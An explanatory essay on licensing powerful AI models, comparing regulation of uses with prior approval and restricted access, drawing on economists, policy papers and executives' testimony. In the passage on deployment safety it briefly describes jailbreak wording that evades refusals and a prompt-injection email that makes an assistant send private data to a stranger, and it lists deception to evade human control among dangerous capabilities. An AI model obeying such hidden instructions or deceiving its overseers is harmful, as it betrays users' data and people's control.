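# Should powerful AI models be licensed? Comparisons with electricity, aircraft, drugs and nuclear material

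## General-purpose technologies, dangerous capabilities and licences

Licensing an AI model would make it illegal to build or release the model without official permission. The licensing authority could attach conditions to a licence and later withdraw it. Researchers, legislators and the heads of some AI companies have proposed such a rule for the most powerful generative models, which are trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions on request. A generative model costs little to use and is useful in almost every line of work. It may also help a few people do great harm, for example by finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. Older technologies had one or other of these features, and the laws governing them differ greatly. Much of the argument about AI is therefore about which older technology's rules lawmakers should follow.

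### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined the term "general purpose technologies" in 1995 for innovations such as the steam engine and electricity, according to the essay *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*. A general purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible in the industries that adopt it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system, semiconductors and the internet among its historical examples.

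*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) checks generative AI against each mark of a general-purpose technology. Estimates of how widely AI has spread differ greatly between surveys. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, found that about 17 per cent used some kind of AI in March 2026. McKinsey had reported 88 per cent the previous November, from a sample weighted towards large corporations. Large firms appear to use AI far more than small ones, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025 but only 13 per cent used it daily, which suggests that use is widespread but often light.

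The evidence of improvement is stronger. Baily and colleagues looked for gains at constant cost, because developers can raise scores by spending more on larger models, data and chips without necessarily improving the technology. They report that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Hardware also improved. A graphics chip that sold for $299 in 2024 did about fifty times as much arithmetic per second as one that sold for $349 in 2007.

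Baily and colleagues' examples of further inventions include chat interfaces, coding assistants, software kits that connect models to robots, and agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most of these come from the software industry. Companies in healthcare, finance and electricity supply were experimenting with generative AI to cut costs, and some of their efforts had disappointed. Whether the technology leads to further inventions is the least settled of the three marks, and it may matter most. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that a general-purpose technology often has its greatest economic effect through the secondary innovations it makes possible.

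Economists differ in how firmly they call AI a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* states without qualification that AI meets all three conditions. An OECD working paper of June 2025, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes from early evidence that generative AI appears to meet them, and Baily and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive". The label is reasonable, though there is some doubt about how much invention will follow outside software.

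### Breadth of use and the worst possible harm

None of the three marks of a general-purpose technology concerns harm. Economists apply the label according to how widely people can use a technology, so it doesn't indicate how much harm someone could do with it. The National Science Board's list includes chemical engineering, which has produced fertiliser and plastics but also nerve gas.

A program can also be dangerous without being general-purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrow drug-discovery program that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic.

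A technology's breadth and danger thus vary separately, and both can be high. Technologies that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Software security is the clearest case in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability can help a company repair its programs or a criminal break into them, which makes it hard to remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial one.

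A dangerous capability, in this debate, is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause mass harm. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. They are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, and define them as highly capable models that *could* have such abilities. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose would have to begin before anyone knows what a new model can do.

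The EU AI Act distinguishes a model's generality from the danger it poses. It defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and uses a separate term, systemic risk, for the risks of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. A regulator can therefore agree with economists that AI is a general-purpose technology and still have to decide whether to license it. Generality does matter to that decision, because restricting a widely used technology deprives many people of some of its benefits.

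### How developers make, release and run a model

A rule has to apply at a particular stage in a model's life, and the stage determines what the rule can catch. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet, then run it through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode patterns general enough for the model to translate, program or answer chemistry questions.

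This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, is a common way to decide which models a rule covers. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

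Developers then post-train the model, which means training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. At this stage they also train it to refuse harmful requests. Next they build the model into a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Other additions let a model use tools and carry out plans. The same weights can therefore be used in a harmless product or a dangerous one.

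Release comes next, but a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Outsiders can see little of this internal use, and a law that applies only when a product goes on sale does not cover it. After release, developers continue to monitor and update the model, so a model that an authority tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

Companies give the public access to a model in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own computers, and customers send requests through an app or an API, which lets one program call another. The company can watch for misuse, block a request, close an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Other companies release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Some companies that keep the weights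 let customers adjust the model through the API, and some that release them also publish the training code and data.

Open weights have advantages. Researchers can study the model directly, a hospital can use it without sending patients' data to another company, and people who could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language. But once a company releases the weights, it loses every means of control it had over the hosted version. Users can remove the model's trained refusals with a modest amount of further training, and nobody can see what they do next. Websites that host the files can delete them, which hinders casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The company can't reverse the release, nor can it reverse the theft of weights it meant to keep private.

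In this debate, a licence means permission from a public authority. The "licence" that often comes with an open-weight model is instead a licence in the copyright sense, a private contract about what users may do with the files.

### From liability to a ban

Governments' legal tools for risky technologies differ mainly in when they apply and who has to prove what. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, though particular statutes depart from it in detail.

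| Tool | When it applies | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Liability: whoever is responsible for harm pays for it | After the harm | The victim must prove the harm and its cause, and often the developer's carelessness as well |
| Disclosure: developers must report facts about a model | Before release and during use | The developer must report but need not prove safety; the authority must prove that a report is missing or false |
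| Mandatory testing: developers must run set tests | Usually before release | The developer must produce results; an authority that wants to stop the release must make the case for stopping it |
| Licence: the activity is illegal without permission | Before the activity begins and for as long as it lasts | The developer must prove that it meets the conditions |
| Restricted access: only approved people may obtain the thing | Before each person obtains it | The person who wants access must prove a legitimate need and, often, adequate security |
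| Ban: nobody may do it | Before anyone begins | No proof of safety helps; the authority need only prove that someone broke the ban |

Liability leaves developers free to choose their own precautions and makes them pay if they choose badly. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether this works better than safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the party responsible could pay for all the harm, whether it would actually face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. For AI, the first consideration favours liability, because developers generally know their models better than an authority does. The second and third favour rules set in advance, because no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic, and the victims of an attack may never learn that a model helped the attacker,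 especially if the attacker ran an open-weight copy at home.

If regulators wait for harm before acting, withdrawing a product can also hurt the people who use it. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) gives an example from Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, when both already had many users. Some had come to depend on the products and were distressed to lose them, so by then both allowing and forbidding the service did some harm.

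Disclosure rules already apply to frontier developers in some places, including California, where the Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in 2026. Mandatory testing goes further and can look much like licensing, since both require the developer to run tests before release. They differ when the results are unclear. A testing rule lets the developer release the model unless the authority can show why it should not, whereas a licensing rule prevents release until the developer has provided enough evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale describe the licensing principle as treating the activity as unlawful until the applicant has proved otherwise.

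Tests of AI models often give unclear results. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. A testing requirement would have allowed these releases, whereas under licensing the developers would have had to wait for an authority to decide whether the safeguards were enough to show that the models were safe.

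Malgieri and Pasquale want licences for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, whatever the size of the underlying model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models through approval regulation, in which the decision depends on tests the developer must run first. It would also require permission before training starts. According to Stanford HAI's 2023 policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing requires a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging models before they reach the market, which would take months if not years to establish. Registration, disclosure and auditing raise many of the same problems, so a government that chooses one of these lighter tools must still decide what developers should measure.

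Restricted access puts the check on the recipient rather than the maker. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, for example, check who is ordering a sequence and whether the sequence is dangerous. The equivalent for a model would be to let only vetted laboratories or security teams use a particular ability. This works only while someone controls access to the weights, because nobody can vet the users of a model that anyone can download.

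One statute can combine several of these tools. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers, which prohibit some uses of AI, tightly regulate high-risk ones, require transparency for others and leave the rest largely alone. The US federal government has been more wary of the stricter tools. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) notes that the executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share their models with federal evaluators but, by its own terms, must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

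### Three positions

People who see AI as similar to electricity would have the law regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from its deployment.

Others compare AI with aircraft and drugs, and would require a public authority to approve each powerful model before its release, using evidence from the developer. Those who compare AI with nuclear material would control the dangerous capability itself by limiting who can obtain it.

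## The case for regulating uses and leaving models alone

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) recommends regulating AI the way industrial countries regulate electricity, through rules on its uses. Building codes set wiring rules to prevent house fires, and product-safety law requires manufacturers to make toasters that don't electrocute people, but these countries never wrote a single code for electricity itself. If a government had set up a Department of Electricity in 1900, its officials would have needed rules for houses, telephones, toys and everything else with a battery or a motor, and the job would have been too complex for them.

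The article contrasts this with nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States put one body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of every civilian and military use of atomic energy. Many energy analysts blame that centralisation for the slow licensing of new American reactors. But accidents and the fear of nuclear war also turned the public against nuclear power, as the article acknowledges, so the slow licensing is weak evidence against central agencies in general.

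Regulation of uses can still be strict with technology companies. The same article criticises Congress for restricting state taxes on internet commerce from 1998, and policymakers for tolerating Uber's disregard of taxi-licensing laws. On this view, a taxi company is still a taxi company if it takes bookings over the internet or uses AI.

In *In Defence of Machines*, a response to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, technology policy consultant Brian Williamson suggests testing whether a rule targets a use by deleting "AI" from each category of "high-risk AI system" and asking whether the rule still makes sense. The proposal classed AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Williamson argues that if this is right, any method of assessing creditworthiness is high-risk, including a loan officer's opinion, because people can be biased, inconsistent and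 sometimes corrupt. A rule that burdens only the software could keep a bank relying on loan officers even where the software is better. In a later article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Williamson argued that if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, a country may need a surveillance law, and that law should apply whether or not the people watching use AI.

The comparison with electricity is a good argument against one code for every use of AI, but a much weaker one for leaving the suppliers of models alone. No single regulator supervised everyone who used electricity, but governments regulated its suppliers. After a series of deaths, New York made power companies bury their overhead wires, and most of the city's supply was off for a time in 1889 and 1890 while the work went on. Governments later regulated the companies that generate and distribute power, whatever their customers did with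 it. A company that runs a large model and sells access through an API resembles a power company more than a toaster manufacturer.

### Motors and word processors

In December 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a related argument to US senators in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Ng distinguished technologies from applications, much as the AI researcher Yann LeCun distinguishes research from products. Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor was a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Officials can list what might go wrong with a blender and write rules to prevent it, but a motor has too many possible uses for them to do the same.

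Some proposals at the time, including a White House executive order, used training compute to judge how risky a model was. Ng compared this with regulating motors by horsepower. He accepted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he wanted the law to regulate medical devices and weapons. He also wanted stricter requirements for applications with more users. A chatbot with 100 million users can mislead far more people than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford to comply. Ng suspected that some large companies favoured licensing because it would keep out competitors.

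The comparison with motors suits harms that depend on the finished product, such as bad medical advice. It is less convincing about expertise, because a more capable model might give a would-be attacker missing knowledge, which a stronger motor cannot do. In 2023, Ng thought the laboratory work would keep bioweapons hard to make, just as winning an Olympic medal remained very hard even though ChatGPT could give sensible advice on it. In software, he expected defenders to gain more than attackers because they can repair the flaws that AI exposes, though he made an exception for a hostile state attacking a regional bank that had no comparable tools. His conclusion therefore depends on how much help models give, which changes as they improve. The number of people using a model is also a poor guide to this kind of danger, since an attack needs only one user.

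The following year, a bill in California led to a dispute over who should be held responsible for misuse. SB 1047, which the governor eventually vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether their models could cause mass harm and to take precautions against it. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, objected in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) that a model is a general-purpose program like a word processor or a web browser. He argued that its creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, and that if the law holds creators liable anyway, only large businesses with well-funded legal teams will dare to make such tools. Mozilla, commenting with two other organisations that support open-source AI, gave the example of a criminal who types a ransom note in a word processor.

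The bill was narrower than some of its critics suggested. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out in reply that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, created no licensing regime, and required a means of shutdown only for models the developer controlled. These limits excluded most small developers, but the bill still covered companies such as Meta, which could afford to train a very large model and wanted to publish the weights.

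Howard (2024) took up their case in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, which distinguishes releasing a model's weights and code from deploying a system that uses them. He would regulate deployment, including deployment inside the developer's own company, and leave release alone, mainly because a released model is so easy to change. One group retrained Qwen 2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. The original model had said that Taiwan had never been a country, but the retrained version called it a sovereign state whose status was in dispute. Under a proposal from the bill's sponsor, the original developer would have remained liable unless someone else had retrained the model with more than 25 per cent of the original compute. Howard concluded that nobody could prove such a changeable model safe before release, so requiring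 proof would amount to banning powerful open-weight models. He later added that, according to legislative staff, the bill's definition had been a drafting error and the original intention was to cover systems.

The ease of retraining also supports the opposite conclusion. A rule on deployment will bind the company that runs a public chatbot but not the person who runs an altered copy at home. The model's release is then the last point at which anyone could have prevented the misuse. Howard concedes that regulating systems built on open-source software can define what is illegal without controlling what people do. He trusts that open models will do more good than harm, as earlier general tools did. One of his examples is the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission before publishing books, whereas the United States protected the press and passed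 narrower laws against such things as libel. His other examples include computers, the internet and encryption. All of these technologies turned out well without general restrictions, but he leaves out explosives and poisons, which governments do restrict.

### Harm that depends on context

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a more detailed reason for looking beyond the model, using the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an employee a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks out people who have revealed a lot about themselves, writes each a persuasive message, and uses the stolen passwords to enter the company's accounts. The attacker's own program connects these steps. A model that receives only the request to write a persuasive email lacks the information needed to distinguish marketing from theft.

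A developer could train the model to refuse every request that might help with phishing, but then honest users would lose a useful tool. It could also give the model much more information about each user, so that the model could better judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would create a new store of private data for attackers to steal. They would rather strengthen existing defences, such as email filters, browser warnings, security features in operating systems and staff training, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the phishing email.

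The argument is convincing for emails meant to persuade. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no step in the attack is malicious in itself, which is hard to accept for the last step, since few people have an innocent reason to use someone else's stolen password. Some requests in biology also have few innocent explanations. A company that hosts a model can find some of the missing context by looking at an account's requests over several weeks. The lack of context is most serious for open-weight models, because no company keeps a record of those requests.

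Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licences on political grounds. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, requiring a licence to develop models would do this, because the requirement would rest on predictions of catastrophe that experts dispute. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so the published probabilities are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. Government funding for better defences, by contrast, would not limit anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to choose measures that people with different values and beliefs could accept, and that would do some good, or at least no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them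 proved false.

People who fear a catastrophe can similarly complain that they have not agreed to bear the risk, and their fears may be as reasonable as other people's doubts. Governments control explosives and dangerous pathogens without waiting for everyone to agree about the danger. So the principle cannot settle the matter alone, though it does mean a restriction needs better evidence than a subsidy does. It also leaves room for some rules about developers. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, support transparency requirements for those who build high-stakes systems.

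Their main alternative is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They sort the policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge that later policies will need, through research, transparency and technical expertise in government;
- preparing for particular dangers, with early warning systems, reports of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI;
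- spreading power more widely, by encouraging competition, open models and more than one regulator.

They expect the first three groups to be useful whatever AI becomes. The last group, which includes open models and wider competition, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

Resilience has a practical advantage over restricting access to models. A laboratory supplier that checks its customers can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The check also still works after someone leaks a model's weights. Restrictions might also create a weakness if they left thousands of products dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

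### Derek Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts much of this account, including its picture of slow economic change, which he agrees fits the evidence. He calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing he has seen about AI. He notes that earlier industries such as meatpacking and coal mining also went through a dangerous period before regulation caught up. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI will start to build better AI, whereas cars, he writes, changed the world without transforming themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

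Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but that AI is exceptional because even its developers don't know in advance what a model will be able to do. He concludes that AI is abnormal and therefore "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

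Thompson does not specify these regulations, so Kapoor and Narayanan supply their own definition of an extraordinary intervention. It has three marks, each with a cost:

| Mark | Cost |
|---|---|
| It is precautionary and acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen | The government restricts an activity without clear evidence that the harm will come, or will come in the form it predicted |
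| It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the company whose product a criminal misuses | The public loses a product's benefits so that a few people cannot abuse it |
| It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order | The restriction escapes the democratic checks that should apply to any limit on freedom |

The more of these three features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. Precaution is also harder to justify when a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk.

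By the same test, how a licensing rule is adopted matters a good deal. If a legislature passed it after public debate, it would have two of the three marks, because it would be precautionary and would burden companies for fear of what criminals might do. If the president imposed the same rule by emergency order, it would also have the third, because it would bypass ordinary lawmaking. Drug licensing is easier to defend on the point about responsibility, because a badly designed drug harms patients who take it as directed. Licensing a model for fear of its own faults would be closer to drug licensing than licensing it for fear of misuse would be.

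Kapoor and Narayanan expect the burden to grow once a government commits to keeping a capability scarce. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb requires hard-to-obtain enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months. A government serious about stopping the spread would have to restrict open weights and even API access. It would then face demands to restrict the next powerful digital technology too. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop, and whether, for example, they would limit the movement of researchers between countries.

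They also cite an earlier scare, similar to the one over encryption software. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Legislators moved from restricting information to punishing its harmful use, the change Howard and Ng wanted for AI.

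The warning about escalation is a prediction, and a legislature could prevent some of that escalation by writing clear limits into a licensing law. It is still reasonable to ask for those limits in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan have a weaker answer to Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities. Backups, early warnings and spare hospital capacity help against many kinds of shock, including some that nobody predicted. But more specialised defences take time to design, and they can't be designed in advance for an ability nobody foresaw.

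### Defences for software and biology

Software security is the best precedent for resilience. In the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Companies began to pay people who reported flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and patched their products more reliably.

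Defenders also adopted tools that outperform any person at finding certain flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs lead to each part of the program. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers could download these tools freely too. Defenders still gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan see language models as a further step in this development. They admit that the earlier transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

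The next transition could be harder because attackers may need less skill. After a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person usually has to work out how to turn it into an attack. A model that could do both would help unskilled attackers, whose most likely victims would be organisations without security staff. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to arrange AI-assisted test attacks on schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and to extend payments for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this important but insufficient.

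In biology, the defences target the steps between having an idea for a weapon and making it. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, that authorities track access to dangerous materials, and that specialists use AI to judge the risk of new compounds. They would also ask trusted experts to try to make something dangerous with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses a layered strategy of this kind and mentions why the defences have to keep changing. Earlier in 2026, scientists showed that AI models could design new viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, but a supplier that checks orders against a list of known pathogens might miss a new design.

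Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the main obstacle is the US federal government's limited ability to do what resilience requires: pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies and spread information quickly to thousands of organisations. Too many people can block a decision, and procedures have multiplied. Restricting AI companies is tempting by comparison, because the president can do it alone and the companies bear most of the burden.

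DNA screening shows how slow the alternative to licensing models can be, even when hardly anyone opposes it. According to Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice and now has support from both parties and the industry, but gridlock in Congress is still blocking binding rules. The latest federal policy covers only research that the government funds. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close the gap with an existing text. A federal standard due to apply from 13 October 2026 also required suppliers to detect sequences by what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that the promised guidance had still not appeared eleven days before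 that date.

Even the targets set by advocates of screening leave gaps for several years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) hope that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers. Almost a fifth of suppliers could still sell without full screening, and the plan relies partly on keeping buyers uncertain about which ones.

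### Users who obey the law and users who break it

The case for regulating uses is strongest where a known organisation uses AI in an activity that a regulator already supervises. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data but did not help with patients who had not yet been diagnosed. A general test of the program's abilities would probably have missed this flaw. A medical regulator that required results from working hospitals could have found it and ordered the hospitals to stop using the program.

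Regulators have similar opportunities in lending, driving and financial trading. They can identify the operator, who wants to stay in business and often already needs a licence for the activity. They can also act on what they learn. For example, they introduced automatic pauses in trading after a sudden market crash in 2010 to which automated trading was thought to have contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor add that rules should depend on the task rather than the sector, because an insurer may use AI to decide claims or merely to read scanned forms. A hospital cannot repair a fault inside a model it bought, so even a law that regulates uses would have to require the developer to share information.

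Rules on how AI is used do not restrain someone who intends to commit a serious crime. Murder, sabotage and breaking into computers are already illegal, and someone willing to risk those penalties will not be deterred by a rule about using AI. Safety rules for toasters work because manufacturers want to keep selling toasters, but a determined attacker has no such incentive to comply. A policy that leaves models alone therefore has to rely on resilience against such attackers, and its success depends on whether defences are ready by the time models can help with serious attacks.

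The two sides partly agree about timing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to an advanced model might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time, but they doubt that the gain could be more than a few months. That might be enough for the makers of widely used software to repair the worst flaws that a new model finds, though many hospitals and schools would take longer to install the repairs. It would make little difference to DNA screening, which will still be incomplete in 2030 on its supporters' own timetable.

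## The case for requiring permission before release

Modern life depends on aircraft and medicines, but both can kill many people if their makers get something wrong. Governments therefore require a company to show an authority that a new airliner or drug is safe enough before selling it, instead of leaving the risk to the courts. The authority can withdraw its permission if trouble appears later. Passengers can't inspect an engine, and people who live under a flight path never agreed to rely on one. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, because a hospital's patients can't check whether a model they have never used will help someone shut down the hospital's computers.

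Anderljung and colleagues list air travel, drug manufacturing, banking and power generation among the industries that already require permission. Companies in these industries must generally get approval before they start, report to the government regularly and follow safety rules.

### Why sector rules might come too late

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues made a detailed case for regulating frontier models. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would need the licences. They accept that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power supply, are useful, but expect such rules to miss some of the most serious risks. They give three reasons, which they call the problems of unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

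Developers can predict fairly well how a model's overall error rate will fall as they add computing power and data, but individual abilities are harder to predict. Some, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, although researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. People discover more abilities after release. Users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it could not do alone. Faults can stay hidden too. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

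The deployment problem is that developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users look for wording that gets round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the model reads. For example, a harmless-looking email might contain text that makes the recipient's AI assistant send their private data to a stranger. Developers will also fail to guard against some abilities they don't know a model has.

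These mistakes become permanent once copies of a model spread. An aviation authority that learns of a defect can ground every aircraft of that type, but no authority can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Thieves could also take a model before its release.

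These problems justify action before release, but not necessarily a licence. Anderljung and colleagues also consider voluntary certification and a supervisor that can fine companies for breaking safety standards. A licence can prevent a breach rather than penalise it afterwards. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where lighter rules look inadequate, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

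A licence to release a model may not be enough, because a developer may use a powerful model internally, test it on a small group of workers, or never intend to release it. Requiring permission to develop a model is less familiar than requiring permission to sell one, but there are precedents in other fields. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs a special certificate and flies under special restrictions, even though its flights are a form of research. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

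### Altman and Amodei change their positions

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. The agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

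Altman later turned against the proposal. When senators asked in May 2025 how prior approval of models would affect America's position in the global AI race, he called it "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). In June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he urged Congress to fund more government testing of models but not to require government approval before release. He wanted the Commerce Department to hire specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

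By October 2026 he was defending a "lighter-touch" approach, arguing that people would do far more good than harm with AI. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. He made an exception for "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. That exception is hard to reconcile with testing that cannot stop a release, because if government scientists found a catastrophic risk and the company disagreed, it could still release the model.

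Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, moved the other way in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed modeling its regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to independent tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios said the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

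Until then, Amodei had preferred disclosure. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have forced companies to do useless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei warns that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the least important ones can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A statute is also much harder to rewrite than a company policy. He therefore had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, and Anthropic instead supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety information. These disclosures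 were supposed to show legislators what a stricter law should cover.

Amodei says that this evidence now exists. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic shared with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. He argues that it showed that frontier models are a real threat to the security of banks, infrastructure and governments, and he expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon. His argument is consistent with his earlier support for disclosure, which he had always meant as preparation for stronger rules. But it relies heavily on one model from his own company, and on a forecast that other dangers will develop in the same way.

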